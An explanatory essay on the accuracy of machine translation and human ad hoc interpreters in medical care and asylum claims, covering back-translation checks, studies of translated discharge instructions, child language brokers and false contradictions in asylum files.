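The experiment probably makes back-translation look safer than it is. The researchers had planted the errors in human translations, so Google Translate was translating back mistakes it had not made, whereas the pharmacist would be using a program to check its own output. Question tables also had an advantage, because the researchers had developed AskQE on the same collection of planted errors. Spanish is also fairly easy for English speakers to guess at. Participants were right about 62% of the time without any aid, and might have done worse with Chinese.

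### When the checker shares the translator's errors

A check is most useful if it makes mistakes on different sentences than the translator does. Suppose a translator gets 10 of 100 sentences wrong. If a checker misses 20% of errors at random, about two will get through. But if the checker has learned the same wrong meanings for the same words, it could miss all ten.

Similar models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text, in which an unusual medical term may be rare and a mistranslation may appear many times. Models also tend to generate probable wording, so a back-translator may produce a sensible sentence where a faithful one would be strange. Using a different company's software may help, but it may still make the same mistakes.

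Oksanen showed how strong this effect can be using manuals for farm machinery. He or she planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages, for example by changing "must" to "should" or removing "not". A small language model then translated the sentences back into English. Excluding errors that deleted a condition, such as "after cleaning", the back-translations revealed 87% of the errors. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, they revealed only 67%. For errors that weakened an obligation, the figure fell from 94% to 30%.

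The model had learned how these instructions are usually worded, so it often restored the correct "must". Its score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so anyone choosing a back-translator by that measure would have picked the one that hid more errors.

Oksanen also trained the same model to read the English and the translation together and report any differences. This raised detection from 22% to 90%. But the checker found only 62% of changed units and flagged about 13% of harmless edits, such as a different decimal separator. When Oksanen checked some of its alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false. A larger model might do better. A simple program that compared numbers and units reliably caught changes to them but also flagged harmless formatting differences. People can make the same comparison by eye, though it wouldn't have helped with "once",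 which contains no digits.

Metzger also found that stronger checkers were better at finding major errors. Language models scored 3,000 of the Pali translations without seeing a human translation. When the scorers were about as capable as the translators, the worst-scoring 10% of translations contained 61.4% of the major errors. With stronger scorers, the worst-scoring 10% contained 81.6%. The stronger scorers also caught all but five of the 127 major errors that the weaker ones caught.

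That test favoured the stronger models, because the same three had also judged which translations contained major errors, this time using a human translation for reference. But Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations separately. When one translation had a major error by those labels and another didn't, the stronger models ranked the bad one as riskier 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the weaker models. The stronger models' lead was therefore real, although people who already translate with the best model will have no stronger one to check the result.

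Adding more checks may help less than expected. Metzger's sample contained 207 major errors. Reviewing the 20% of translations that looked worst after back-translation would have found 139 of them. Reviewing the 20% that looked riskiest based on unusual Pali and disagreement between systems would have found 147. If the two methods had missed errors independently, using both would have found about 187. But 128 of the errors were the same, so using both would have found only 158. Some errors are subtle enough for almost any method to miss, so this overlap need not mean that the models had learned the same mistakes.

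### How many errors remain after a check

How far to trust a translation that passes a check depends partly on how many were bad to begin with. Suppose that 10% of translations are bad, and that a check catches 60% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 translations:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40 | 60 | 100 |
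| Good | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 translations that pass, 40 are bad, or about 5%. The check has roughly halved the risk. In general, if b is the share of bad translations, d the share of those that the check detects and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, the share of bad translations among those that pass is:

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

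The invented figures are close to the results for back-translation in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, where people rejected 62% of unsafe translations and 19.5% of safe ones. If one translation in ten is bad, about 4% of the translations that passed would be bad at the rates for question tables, and about 7% at the rates with no aid. These estimates assume that people would behave as they did in the experiment, where half the translations were unsafe. People who rarely meet a bad translation may become less careful.

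The check also flags 240 translations, of which 180 are good. If only 2% of translations were bad, about 94% of the flagged ones would be good. A nurse might accept that many false alarms if each flagged translation could go to a professional for correction. With nobody to ask, the nurse has to delay the message, reword it or ignore the warning, and may learn to ignore warnings if most turn out to be false.

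Longer texts are more likely to contain an error that the check misses. Suppose the 5% figure applies to single sentences, and every sentence of a 20-sentence leaflet passes. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one sentence is bad is about 66%. Errors tend to cluster in difficult texts, so the figure for a typical leaflet would be lower, but the leaflet would still be much less reliable than any one of its sentences.

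## Relatives, children and untrained staff as interpreters

Long before translation apps, a nurse who shared no language with a patient would look for someone who spoke both languages, such as the patient's daughter, a cleaner or a receptionist. These are ad hoc interpreters, untrained people who interpret because they are at hand. The nurse can't check their work any more than she can check an app's. Suppose she says "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better" and the daughter repeats it in Vietnamese. The nurse may suspect that something is missing if the daughter says only two words, but if the daughter talks for about the right length of time and her mother nods, the nurse can't tell whether the daughter said "stop" or "do not stop".

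An interpreter's mistake can also end up in the patient's file. Rabotin (2026) found that, in simulated English and Spanish consultations, AI software for writing clinical notes copied interpreters' errors into the notes.

Ad hoc interpreting is still common in some places. Jakobsson, Ventovaara and colleagues (2025), in *Communication across language barriers in Nordic paediatric oncology care*, surveyed nurses and doctors at 20 children's cancer centres between 2016 and 2022. When they had no interpreter, about three-quarters of the nurses and 70% of the doctors sometimes or often relied on an adult relative. About half the nurses and just over a quarter of the doctors sometimes or often relied on a child, who could be the patient or a sibling. The other aid they used most often was a translation website. Fewer than one in five had any training in working with an interpreter.

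The American figures are lower but harder to interpret. *Use of Untrained Interpreters in the Inpatient Setting* (2026) examined 23,245 clinical notes about patients at a large hospital who preferred a language other than English. Staff had recorded a professional interpreter in 25.5% of the notes and an ad hoc one in 2.6%, spread over 14.9% of admissions. Most of the ad hoc interpreters were relatives, and nearly three-quarters of these notes gave no reason for using them. But most of the 23,245 notes mentioned no interpreter. Some of those probably involved no conversation, while in others a relative may have interpreted without anyone recording it. Martin (2026), in *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, cites a recent finding that ad hoc interpreters, once the most common form of help, took part in only 4% of interpreted medical encounters.

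### Errors in recorded consultations

The best-known evidence on interpreters' errors comes from a 2003 study by the American paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues. They recorded 13 visits to a children's clinic in which someone interpreted between English and Spanish, and found 396 errors, or about 31 per visit. They judged that 63% of the errors could have had clinical consequences. One interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears. Another left out a question about drug allergies, and another said that a cream meant for a rash on the face should go on the whole body. Professional hospital interpreters made some of the 396 errors.

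A larger study by Flores and colleagues, published in 2012, covered 57 visits to two children's emergency departments. Professionals interpreted in 20 visits and ad hoc interpreters in 27, and the other 10 had no interpreter. The researchers found 1,884 errors, of which 18% could have had clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professionals, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

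These percentages are shares of errors, not errors per visit. An interpreter who makes 40 errors, 10% of them dangerous, makes four dangerous errors, while one who makes ten, 30% of them dangerous, makes three. The figures therefore don't show that an ad hoc interpreter makes a visit almost twice as dangerous as a professional does, or that having no interpreter is slightly safer than having an untrained one.

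In the 2012 study, professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, of which 2% were potentially harmful. Those with less training made a median of 33, of which 12% were potentially harmful. Multiplying these figures suggests about one potentially harmful error in every four visits for the first group and four per visit for the second, though combining a median with an overall percentage gives only a rough estimate. Years of experience made no significant difference. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) single out the effect of training in their review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, which found no agreement on whether interpreting works best in person, by telephone or by video.

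Relatives may also add things the patient never said. Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, recorded 20 emergency interviews in Tehran with patients who spoke Azeri but not Persian. They asked the patients' relatives to translate everything without adding or omitting anything. Two Azeri-speaking doctors then reviewed the recordings. One counted 61 errors and the other 66, and each counted 41 additions and 14 omissions, mostly in what the relatives told the doctor on the patient's behalf. By their counts, just over a third of the errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment, although the paper's discussion gives the share as about half.

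All 15 relatives who lived with a patient added something to the patient's answers, while most of the five who lived elsewhere did not. These additions may be true, since a daughter who lives with her mother may know the time of her mother's last tablets better than her mother does. But the doctor thinks the information comes from the patient, and may draw the wrong conclusion about what the patient remembers.

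### Children who interpret for their families

Children who interpret or translate for their families are called child language brokers. A 2006 study by Chao, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that more than 70% of adolescents from Mexican immigrant families did this. According to The Psychologist, nobody knows how many child language brokers there are in the UK. It describes tasks ranging from going shopping with a parent to interpreting for the police.

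For *Hidden care*, Narchal and Hembrow (2024) interviewed 14 people in Sydney who had started interpreting for their parents between the ages of 7 and 16. The participants had dealt with letters, bills and medical appointments. Some parents also left decisions to them, and one participant decided how much to offer for the family's home.

All 14 said they had softened or otherwise altered distressing information to protect their parents. One woman, Helen, had to give her mother a cancer diagnosis. She called it "the best cancer you can possibly get" and did not mention that it had spread. She wanted to reassure her mother, but she also didn't know how to say "metastasized" in Arabic. Another, Alexa, hid her feelings because her parents watched her face to see how bad the news was.

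Dina's father was reluctant to have treatment, so she and her brothers told him only what they wanted him to know. She feared he would panic if she listed all the risks of a procedure, and she wanted him to live longer. A doctor in such a case might believe the patient had heard the risks and agreed to them. Narchal and Hembrow do not say how old the participants were at the time, and some may have been adults. An adult daughter has the same reasons as a child to soften bad news, but a child is less likely to know the medical words or to feel able to refuse to interpret.

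Interpreting can also harm the child. *Interpreter Child Syndrome Leading to Parentification and Anxiety in a Refugee Girl* (Yolal Karimov, 2025) describes a nine-year-old Syrian refugee who interpreted for her mother for 10 to 15 hours a week, including at gynaecological and mental health appointments. She became anxious, developed physical symptoms and fell behind at school. A single case can't show how often this happens or separate the effects of interpreting from those of being a refugee.

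Other children benefit. Some of the Sydney participants said interpreting had brought them closer to their parents, although many also felt they had lost part of their childhood. Shen, Kim and Benner (2019), in *Burdened or Efficacious?*, followed Chinese American adolescents into early adulthood. Those who felt burdened by interpreting reported feeling more alienated from their parents, and later had more depressive symptoms, than those who felt capable or did not interpret. Adolescents who were proficient in both languages were more likely to feel capable. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether children can cope with interpreting and on what they have to interpret, which can range from a bus timetable to a parent's cancer diagnosis.

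### How people and machines fail

Translation software, unlike a relative, has no motive to spare a patient's feelings or talk her into surgery, and it lets her speak without a relative listening. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, Hudelson and Chappuis (2024) asked 14 health professionals in Geneva to use a translation app or device with their patients. One patient with prostate problems said he would feel more at ease discussing them through the app. Another thought it would help her sister, who depended on a controlling husband to translate. Of the 30 patients who answered a question about private matters, 23 considered the app at least as acceptable as an interpreter. But an app may send what patients say to a company's servers, so the researchers told staff not to let the company review voice recordings.

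Voice translation software first turns speech into text, then translates the text and reads the result aloud, so errors can occur before translation begins. In Geneva, the software had trouble with hesitations, Maghrebi Arabic and a Spanish speaker who used the French word "rendez-vous". It turned "one, two, three" into 123. When a speaker asked "You don't have hypertension?" with only a rising tone to mark the question, the app produced a statement.

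If the app displays its transcript, speakers who can read their own language can check that it transcribed their words correctly before translating them. The researchers had to call an interpreter for two illiterate patients, who were upset by the app and struggled to use it. All 20 patients in the Tehran study were illiterate, so an app might have been a poor substitute for their relatives.

Software also often lacks context that a relative has. In Spanish, "Dejó de tomarlas en mayo" can mean either he or she stopped taking them in May. A daughter who knows that her mother is talking about her late husband will say "he". An app translating only this sentence has no basis for choosing a pronoun, and if it outputs "she", the doctor may think the patient's sister stopped taking the tablets.

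A human interpreter can say "I didn't understand that" or "Do you mean the white tablets?" Professionals learn to do this, and *Interpreter errors are common* advises interpreters who can't keep up to ask people to slow down or repeat themselves. Untrained interpreters don't always do so. When Dina struggled with technical language as a child, her father would get frustrated and ask why he sent her to school, and a child treated that way has good reason to guess.

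In Geneva, patients and staff frowned or laughed at strange translations, and usually rephrased what they had said or asked for clarification. Hudelson and Chappuis did not systematically check the translations for accuracy, so plausible mistakes may have gone unnoticed. A chatbot can itself ask a question before translating if the user tells it to, but it first has to detect that something is unclear. There is little evidence on how reliably current voice systems do this in real consultations.

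### Comparing machines with the help available

Supporters of machine translation can argue that comparing it with the best professional interpreter is unfair when no professional is available. A patient with chest pain at three in the morning may have a choice between an app, a ten-year-old son and gestures. If the app is better than the other two, using it helps the patient even if a professional would make far fewer mistakes.

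The interpreter shortage behind this argument is real. In *Child interpreters*, an opinion piece in CALÓ News, a researcher draws on the documented experiences of 26 people aged 10 to 18, and more than 120 of college age, who interpreted in health care as children. Most said they did it mainly because nobody else could. Without an interpreter, families often have to choose between postponing an appointment and having a child interpret. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, families said they would use AI in the evenings, at weekends and for quick questions, when getting an interpreter seemed difficult.

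It is much less clear whether an app does better than a relative, because no studies seem to compare them directly. Researchers usually compare software with professionals. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, found clinically significant errors in 33.3% of passages translated by the app and 4.8% of those translated by interpreters. The 22% that Flores and colleagues (2012) reported for ad hoc interpreters doesn't show that relatives are safer than the app, because it is the share of errors that were significant, whereas the 33.3% is the share of passages, averaging 78.5 words, that contained a significant error.

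A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to an app or to their own relatives, record the conversations and have bilingual clinicians count the dangerous errors per visit. A laboratory study with bilingual volunteers reading from a script would miss some of the most serious errors, because a volunteer has no reason to hide a cancer diagnosis, as a relative might.

Apps may be least useful for some of the patients who most often rely on relatives. In *Use of Untrained Interpreters in the Inpatient Setting*, recorded ad hoc interpreting was more common among speakers of languages other than Spanish, and the patients involved tended to be older and sicker. In Geneva, staff were satisfied with communication through the app in 24 of 34 consultations in European languages, but only 4 of 18 in other languages. They also avoided using it for emotional conversations and obtaining consent,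 where a relative's conflict of interest may matter most. An app could still be better than a relative for these patients, but good results in Spanish don't show that it is.

The help available also depends on what a hospital is willing to pay for. Martin cites a survey of 861 American hospitals in which 92% offered interpreting by telephone. There, the realistic alternative to an app is often a professional on the phone, whom US federal rules generally favour over a relative. Hospitals nearly always pay for interpreters themselves, which gives them a reason to replace interpreters with software. If a hospital cuts its interpreting budget because staff have an app, it can't then justify the app by saying that no interpreters are available. Still, several Geneva nurses preferred the app because telephone interpreters were not always available quickly and were often in noisy places.

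The standard for machine translation should also depend on urgency. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal to approve AI translation of medical instructions only if patients understand it at least as well as certified human translation. That is reasonable for a leaflet that a hospital will hand out for years, because the hospital has time to hire a translator. But if the same standard were applied to the patient with chest pain, the ten-year-old might have to interpret.

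A relative can stay in the room while an app translates. A patient's adult daughter, for example, could listen and point out mistakes, such as a missing "not". The app would also make it harder for her to leave out bad news without her mother noticing. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and it wouldn't help a patient who wants to talk to the doctor without her family there.

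## Translation errors in medical care

Patients usually leave hospital with written instructions about their medicines, what to expect and when to come back. Researchers have tested machine translation more on these instructions than on spoken consultations. The instructions are convenient to test because the hospital keeps a copy, and they are important because patients have to follow them at home without a clinician to ask.

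### From the clinician to the patient

Suppose a doctor discharges a boy from an emergency department on a Saturday. She writes half a page of instructions in English, partly from a template, ending with "Call your PCP if he is limping." Software translates the page into Vietnamese, and a nurse prints it and goes through it with the boy's mother. On Monday, the mother has to decide whether he is walking oddly enough to call someone.

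A doctor can prevent some errors by replacing abbreviations with plain words before translating. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested three programs, and none clearly translated "PCP", short for "primary care physician", into Portuguese or Albanian. The doctor could write "family doctor" instead.

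A qualified translator could compare the Vietnamese with the English, as US rules require for critical documents. But hospitals get a professional translation within two hours only in exceptional cases and more often wait several days, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025). Translators might be quicker if they edited a machine draft, an approach that *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) examines. A doctor who can't wait could try back-translation. When Mehandru and colleagues tested it with physicians, it exposed some dangerous errors but missed others.

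A nurse who gives a mother a machine-translated page of instructions for her son's care can ask her to explain in her own words what she will do. Clinicians call this teach-back, and *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for routine machine-translated discharge instructions. If the mother says she will call when her son is tired, but the original instructions say something else, the nurse knows something has gone wrong. Someone has to translate the mother's answer, ideally an interpreter who can also read the translated page. Once the family has gone home, nobody is likely to compare the translation with the original unless the boy comes back.

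### A comparison with professional translators

Martos and colleagues studied 34 sets of instructions, each 76 to 1,177 words long, that Seattle Children's Hospital issued in the year to May 2024. Software and professional translators each translated them into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali, and the researchers divided them into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators then scored each section without knowing whether a person or a program had translated it. The researchers called an error clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. When a translator was unsure, two paediatricians decided.

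The table shows how many sections, and how many complete sets, contained at least one such error:

| Language | Sections, software | Sections, professionals | Complete sets, software | Complete sets, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals. The difference between 24% (eight) and 12% (four) of complete sets could easily be chance. In the other three languages, the software did much worse. The professionals also made many errors. A set had between four and five sections on average, so errors in one in five Chinese sections were enough to affect 20 of the 34 sets.

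One instruction told parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding. The translation told them to check that "the test tube is in the right place". Another translation turned a warning about changes in sensation after surgery into "Changes in poetry". A third left out an instruction for patients to take their rescue medication if they felt unwell. The paper doesn't say which languages these errors were in, or whether a person or the software made them.

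A parent who has learned to use a feeding tube might guess what "test tube" meant, and few people would think "poetry" was the intended word. The missing advice about rescue medication would be much harder to notice.

The translators may sometimes have guessed which version came from the software, because it read less naturally in all four languages. That could have led them to score it more harshly, although they rated the severity of errors almost the same in the two Spanish versions. Different people scored each language, so stricter scoring may explain part of the gap between Spanish and Chinese. Differences between scorers can't explain the gap between 92% and 13% in Somali, because the same person scored both versions of each section.

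The software was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built for translation rather than a large language model. The hospital's language staff preferred it after a small trial, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would hallucinate. The hospital also tried to improve the system with its own translated leaflets, including 1,917 in Spanish and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff found that this helped only in Vietnamese, so the researchers used the standard version for Spanish and Chinese. Microsoft did not offer this customization for Somali.

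### Tests of language models

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Kokorelias and colleagues give the Russian figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

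Two members of that team, Elaine Khoong and Alicia Fernandez, had worked on a similar study in 2019. According to Wu and colleagues, it found that Google Translate was accurate for 92% of Spanish sentences and 81% of Chinese ones. The newer Chinese result suggests that the software improved, though the two studies may have used sentences of different difficulty.

The best results came from a Boston study of Claude Sonnet 3.5, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026). The researchers refined their prompt on small batches of instructions, then had the model translate 100 others that doctors had written for real patients. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations. Average scores were at least 4.8 out of 5 for completeness, fluency, meaning, severity of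 errors and overall quality.

Only one translation scored low enough to need further review, because one reviewer marked down "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion". The team decided this was one of several acceptable terms and the disagreement reflected regional differences in Spanish. So none of the 100 translations was unacceptable, although with a sample of that size the true rate of unacceptable translations could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no human translations for comparison, and the reviewers knew they were scoring a model. It covered only Spanish, in which even the older system in Seattle did well.

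Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. They wrote four short sets of instructions based on real ones, and one professional translator per language scored all the translations. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference between programs was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

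In instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into the Albanian word for appointments. The English word presumably referred to how far along the pregnancy was. The translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations, but ChatGPT-4 left out "fetal" when it translated "fetal heart rate" into Albanian. A pregnant woman could have thought the result described her own heart.

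The paper's counts of harmful errors do not agree. Its summary counts five for Copilot and Google Translate combined, but its results list two affected sets in Albanian and one in Portuguese for each program, which makes six. Each program produced only 12 translations, so a single error makes a noticeable difference, and the fact that ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors is weak evidence that it is safe.

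### Why the results differ

The error rate reported for a translation depends on what a study counts. Suppose that software gets 90% of sentences right, and that a section has four sentences. If errors occur independently, the chance that the whole section is right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The error rate is then 10% if the study counts sentences and about 34% if it counts sections. This may explain part of the difference between Kong's results and those from Seattle.

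It can't explain why 88% of the Chinese sets in Seattle contained clinically impactful errors, while at most 6% of complete sets in Kong's study contained potentially harmful ones. Better software is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because the 6% maximum also applied to Google Translate. The Seattle study probably used a much stricter standard. It counted errors that might only delay care, and by that standard even professional translators made errors in 59% of the Chinese sets.

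Error counts can depend as much on who scores the translations as on the software. The Vietnamese translator in Wu's study found no potentially harmful errors by any of the three programs and left no specific comments. In Seattle, translators found clinically impactful errors in 82% of the Vietnamese sets. The software and texts differed, but Wu's single Vietnamese translator, who scored 12 short pages, may also have been more lenient. Automatic scoring won't settle such disagreements. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes a 2026 study in which automatic scores and human reviewers disagreed about Spanish translations of discharge instructions.

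Some texts are also easier to translate than others. Doctors' notes contain abbreviations, typing errors and unfinished sentences, whereas standard leaflets have usually been edited. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the poorer Russian results to the complexity of the doctors' sentences, but complexity alone can't explain why Russian did worse than Spanish if the same English sentences were translated into all three languages.

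Machine translation can get even short, common phrases wrong in some languages. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked native speakers to judge translations of 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. HealthDay (2024) reports on a study of standard instructions for children's conditions, in which software did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but much worse in Haitian Creole.

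A correct translation can still cause difficulties for patients, and a score that measures only accuracy could miss these problems. Wu's translators wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could find the medicines at an American pharmacy. Google Translate replaced an English medical abbreviation with its Portuguese equivalent, which Brazilian patients would not recognise.

ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are old models, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. A hospital would still need to test the system it plans to use on its own instructions and in its patients' languages.

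### Spoken consultations

Feinberg and colleagues compared the Google Translate app with interpreters on 14 passages from recordings of real consultations, with every "um" and "ah" left in. In early 2026, a researcher read each passage into the app on a phone, once for each of six languages. Interpreters translated the original recordings into the same languages.

Professionals who had not seen the original English translated all the results back into English. Two researchers compared the back-translations with the original passages and marked the errors. A clinician with 25 years of experience then decided which errors were clinically significant, without knowing the language or whether the app or an interpreter had made them.

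| Language | Passages with clinically significant errors, app | Passages with clinically significant errors, interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Total | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one example, a doctor's "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient could take this to mean the medicine was only for days without a headache. The paper doesn't say whether the app or an interpreter made this error.

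The interpreters had completed four-week courses and worked in the local community, but none had national certification. Three of their four clinically significant errors were in Amharic. The cause could be the Amharic interpreter, the person who translated the results back, or chance. A different interpreter could have changed the result substantially.

The abstract and the results section report different test statistics for the same comparison. For clinical errors, the abstract gives a chi-square of 45.07 and the results section gives 24.00. For linguistic errors, the figures are 19.78 and 7.12. The paper says it used McNemar's test, which considers only the passages where one side made an error and the other did not:

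χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and c is the number that only the interpreter got wrong. The app had 24 more clinically significant errors, so b − c is 24. The result is largest when c is zero, which gives 24²/24, or 24. The abstract's 45.07 is therefore impossible with the published counts, but the 24.00 in the results section fits them. A result of 24.00 also means that c is zero, so the app failed on all four passages that an interpreter got wrong.

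The difference is large by either figure, but the test treats the 84 pairs as independent when they came from only 14 English passages. One confusing passage could produce errors in all six languages. The study also covered only what doctors said, not patients' replies, and neither the app nor the interpreters could request clarification.

### Errors and harm to patients

These studies measured translation errors but did not track injuries to patients. Martos, Carreras Tartak, Wu, Feinberg and their colleagues collected scores for nearly 1,500 translated passages or sets of instructions, but they produced the translations for research and did not give them to patients. "Potentially harmful" means that a translator or clinician thought the error might cause harm. The studies document no case of a patient harmed by machine translation, but they don't show that such cases are rare, because the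 researchers did not look for them in hospital incident reports or legal claims.

A mistranslated instruction harms a patient only if the patient reads it, believes it and acts on it before anyone corrects it. A mother may ignore a wrong dose because the pharmacist told her the right one, or she may take the wrong dose and still recover. The share of translations with serious errors could therefore be much higher than the share of patients harmed, but these studies don't include the figures needed to calculate one from the other.

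Kokorelias and colleagues advise staff to record which translation tool and language they used, and hospitals to monitor safety problems related to language. If a hospital discovered that its software mistranslated the name of a drug, it could use these records to find the patients who had received that translation. Without them, it would have to search every discharge, and might have only the English version on file.

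There is better evidence that language barriers themselves harm patients. Kokorelias and colleagues list misdiagnosis, inappropriate treatment, more frequent readmission and, in some cases, preventable death. Refusing to translate is therefore also risky. These harms are not evidence that machine translation is dangerous, since many of the patients may have had no translation at all.

### Speed and emergency care

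Software can translate a discharge sheet in seconds at any hour, and many patients would otherwise get the sheet in English. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in that language. Imperial College London describes a similar problem in North West London, where staff often give families discharge information in English or through unverified, informal translations.

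The argument for software is strongest in Spanish, where the Seattle system did about as well as professionals and a hospital could avoid a wait of several days. It is much weaker in Somali. A Somali-speaking parent who is given an English sheet knows that she can't read it and may ask for help, but a wrong translation may stop her from asking. Hospitals could reduce this risk by printing the English beside the translation, so that a bilingual relative, pharmacist or doctor could compare them later.

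Staff also want speed when the stakes are high. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, an emergency paediatrician said consent forms should be translated, but that it "has to be instant for our pace of work". Kokorelias and colleagues would require a professional interpreter for discussions about consent. They would allow software for routine discharge instructions if staff checked that patients had understood them. However, some of the errors in Seattle were in ordinary discharge instructions and could have harmed a child.

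Some emergency departments already use translation devices. *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (Southern Trust, 2024) describes a pilot of a handheld device at two hospitals in Northern Ireland, Craigavon Area and Daisy Hill. The device translates speech and text in up to 108 languages, but the number of languages is not a measure of how well it translates each one. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Monash Health in Melbourne is testing a tool it is developing with the company Heidi, starting with ten languages.

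Mc Donagh (2026) reported in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* that the Dublin hospital was still looking for a supplier of translation software in July 2026. It wanted the software for urgent situations and for short appointments where staff ask quick questions about a patient's medical history. Most of its 9,382 interpreter bookings in 2025 were for in-person visits of less than an hour. The hospital's procurement documents only describe what it planned to buy, so they don't show how well any product worked there.

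Staff without an interpreter may already be using something less suitable than an approved translation tool. *Breaking the language barrier*, a study of interpreter use at Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, says that Irish health care often relies on untrained relatives and friends or tools such as Google Translate. An approved tool could at least protect patients' data and keep a record of its translations.

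Ukrainian and Russian accounted for more than a third of the interpreter bookings at St James's. In Kong's study, translations of written English were less accurate in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese. A doctor can reread and correct written English before it is translated, but a patient answering questions about past illnesses would be speaking Russian or Ukrainian into the device.

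## Translation errors in asylum claims, police stops and courts

Asylum officials have to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth, often with little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. Someone who fled a militia, for example, seldom has papers to prove it. Officials therefore compare what the applicant said at different times and treat contradictions as grounds for doubt. The Independent reports that in 2023 the British Home Office refused asylum to two Honduran sisters whose accounts it called "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence". The inconsistencies may have been real, but an official who read only English could not have distinguished them from translation errors.

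Wrongly refusing an asylum claim can send someone back to danger, which international law calls refoulement. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) proposes the term "linguistic refoulement" for cases in which a government sends someone back to danger because of the language they speak.

### How a mistranslation can look like a lie

An asylum applicant may tell the same story several times over a year or more. An Egyptian man whose appeal came before Britain's Upper Tribunal had a screening interview in July 2023 and a full interview a year later. His evidence also included a purported record of his conviction by an Alexandria court.

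Suppose that an Afghan woman applies for asylum in the United States. She speaks Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, and reads no English. Applicants must complete the form entirely in English, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group. She writes in Dari that armed men came on 1399/7/15 and that she hid with her "mama". A friend pastes her story into a translation app, and she signs the result. The date is 6 October 2020 in the solar calendar long used in Afghanistan, but the friend converts only the year and takes the 7 to mean July. The app translates "mama" as "midwife", its meaning in the Persian of Iran, but in Dari the word means a mother's brother.

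Since September 2023, asylum applicants who are not already in deportation proceedings have had to bring their own interpreter to the interview, according to Fronteras Desk's *Asylum seekers must now provide their own interpreters. Advocates say that's impossible*. The woman brings a cousin, who correctly tells the officer that the men came in October and that the woman hid with her uncle. The officer now has conflicting accounts of when the men came and where she hid.

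Her supporting papers also need translating, and an officer may read her social media posts through a translation website. If the case reaches a judge, the file may contain nothing in Dari. The woman could clear up the contradiction by producing her original statement, but she can't read the form, so she may not know that it is wrong.

Claimants often also have to show that their documents are reliable. In another British appeal, the Upper Tribunal quoted a judge who put that burden on the appellant and noted internal problems in the appellant's translated court documents. A judge who reads only the English version can't easily tell whether an oddity comes from forgery, a clerk's mistake or the translation.

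Even a low error rate can produce many false contradictions. If 30 details appear in both the form and the interview, and each has an independent 2% chance of being mistranslated, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

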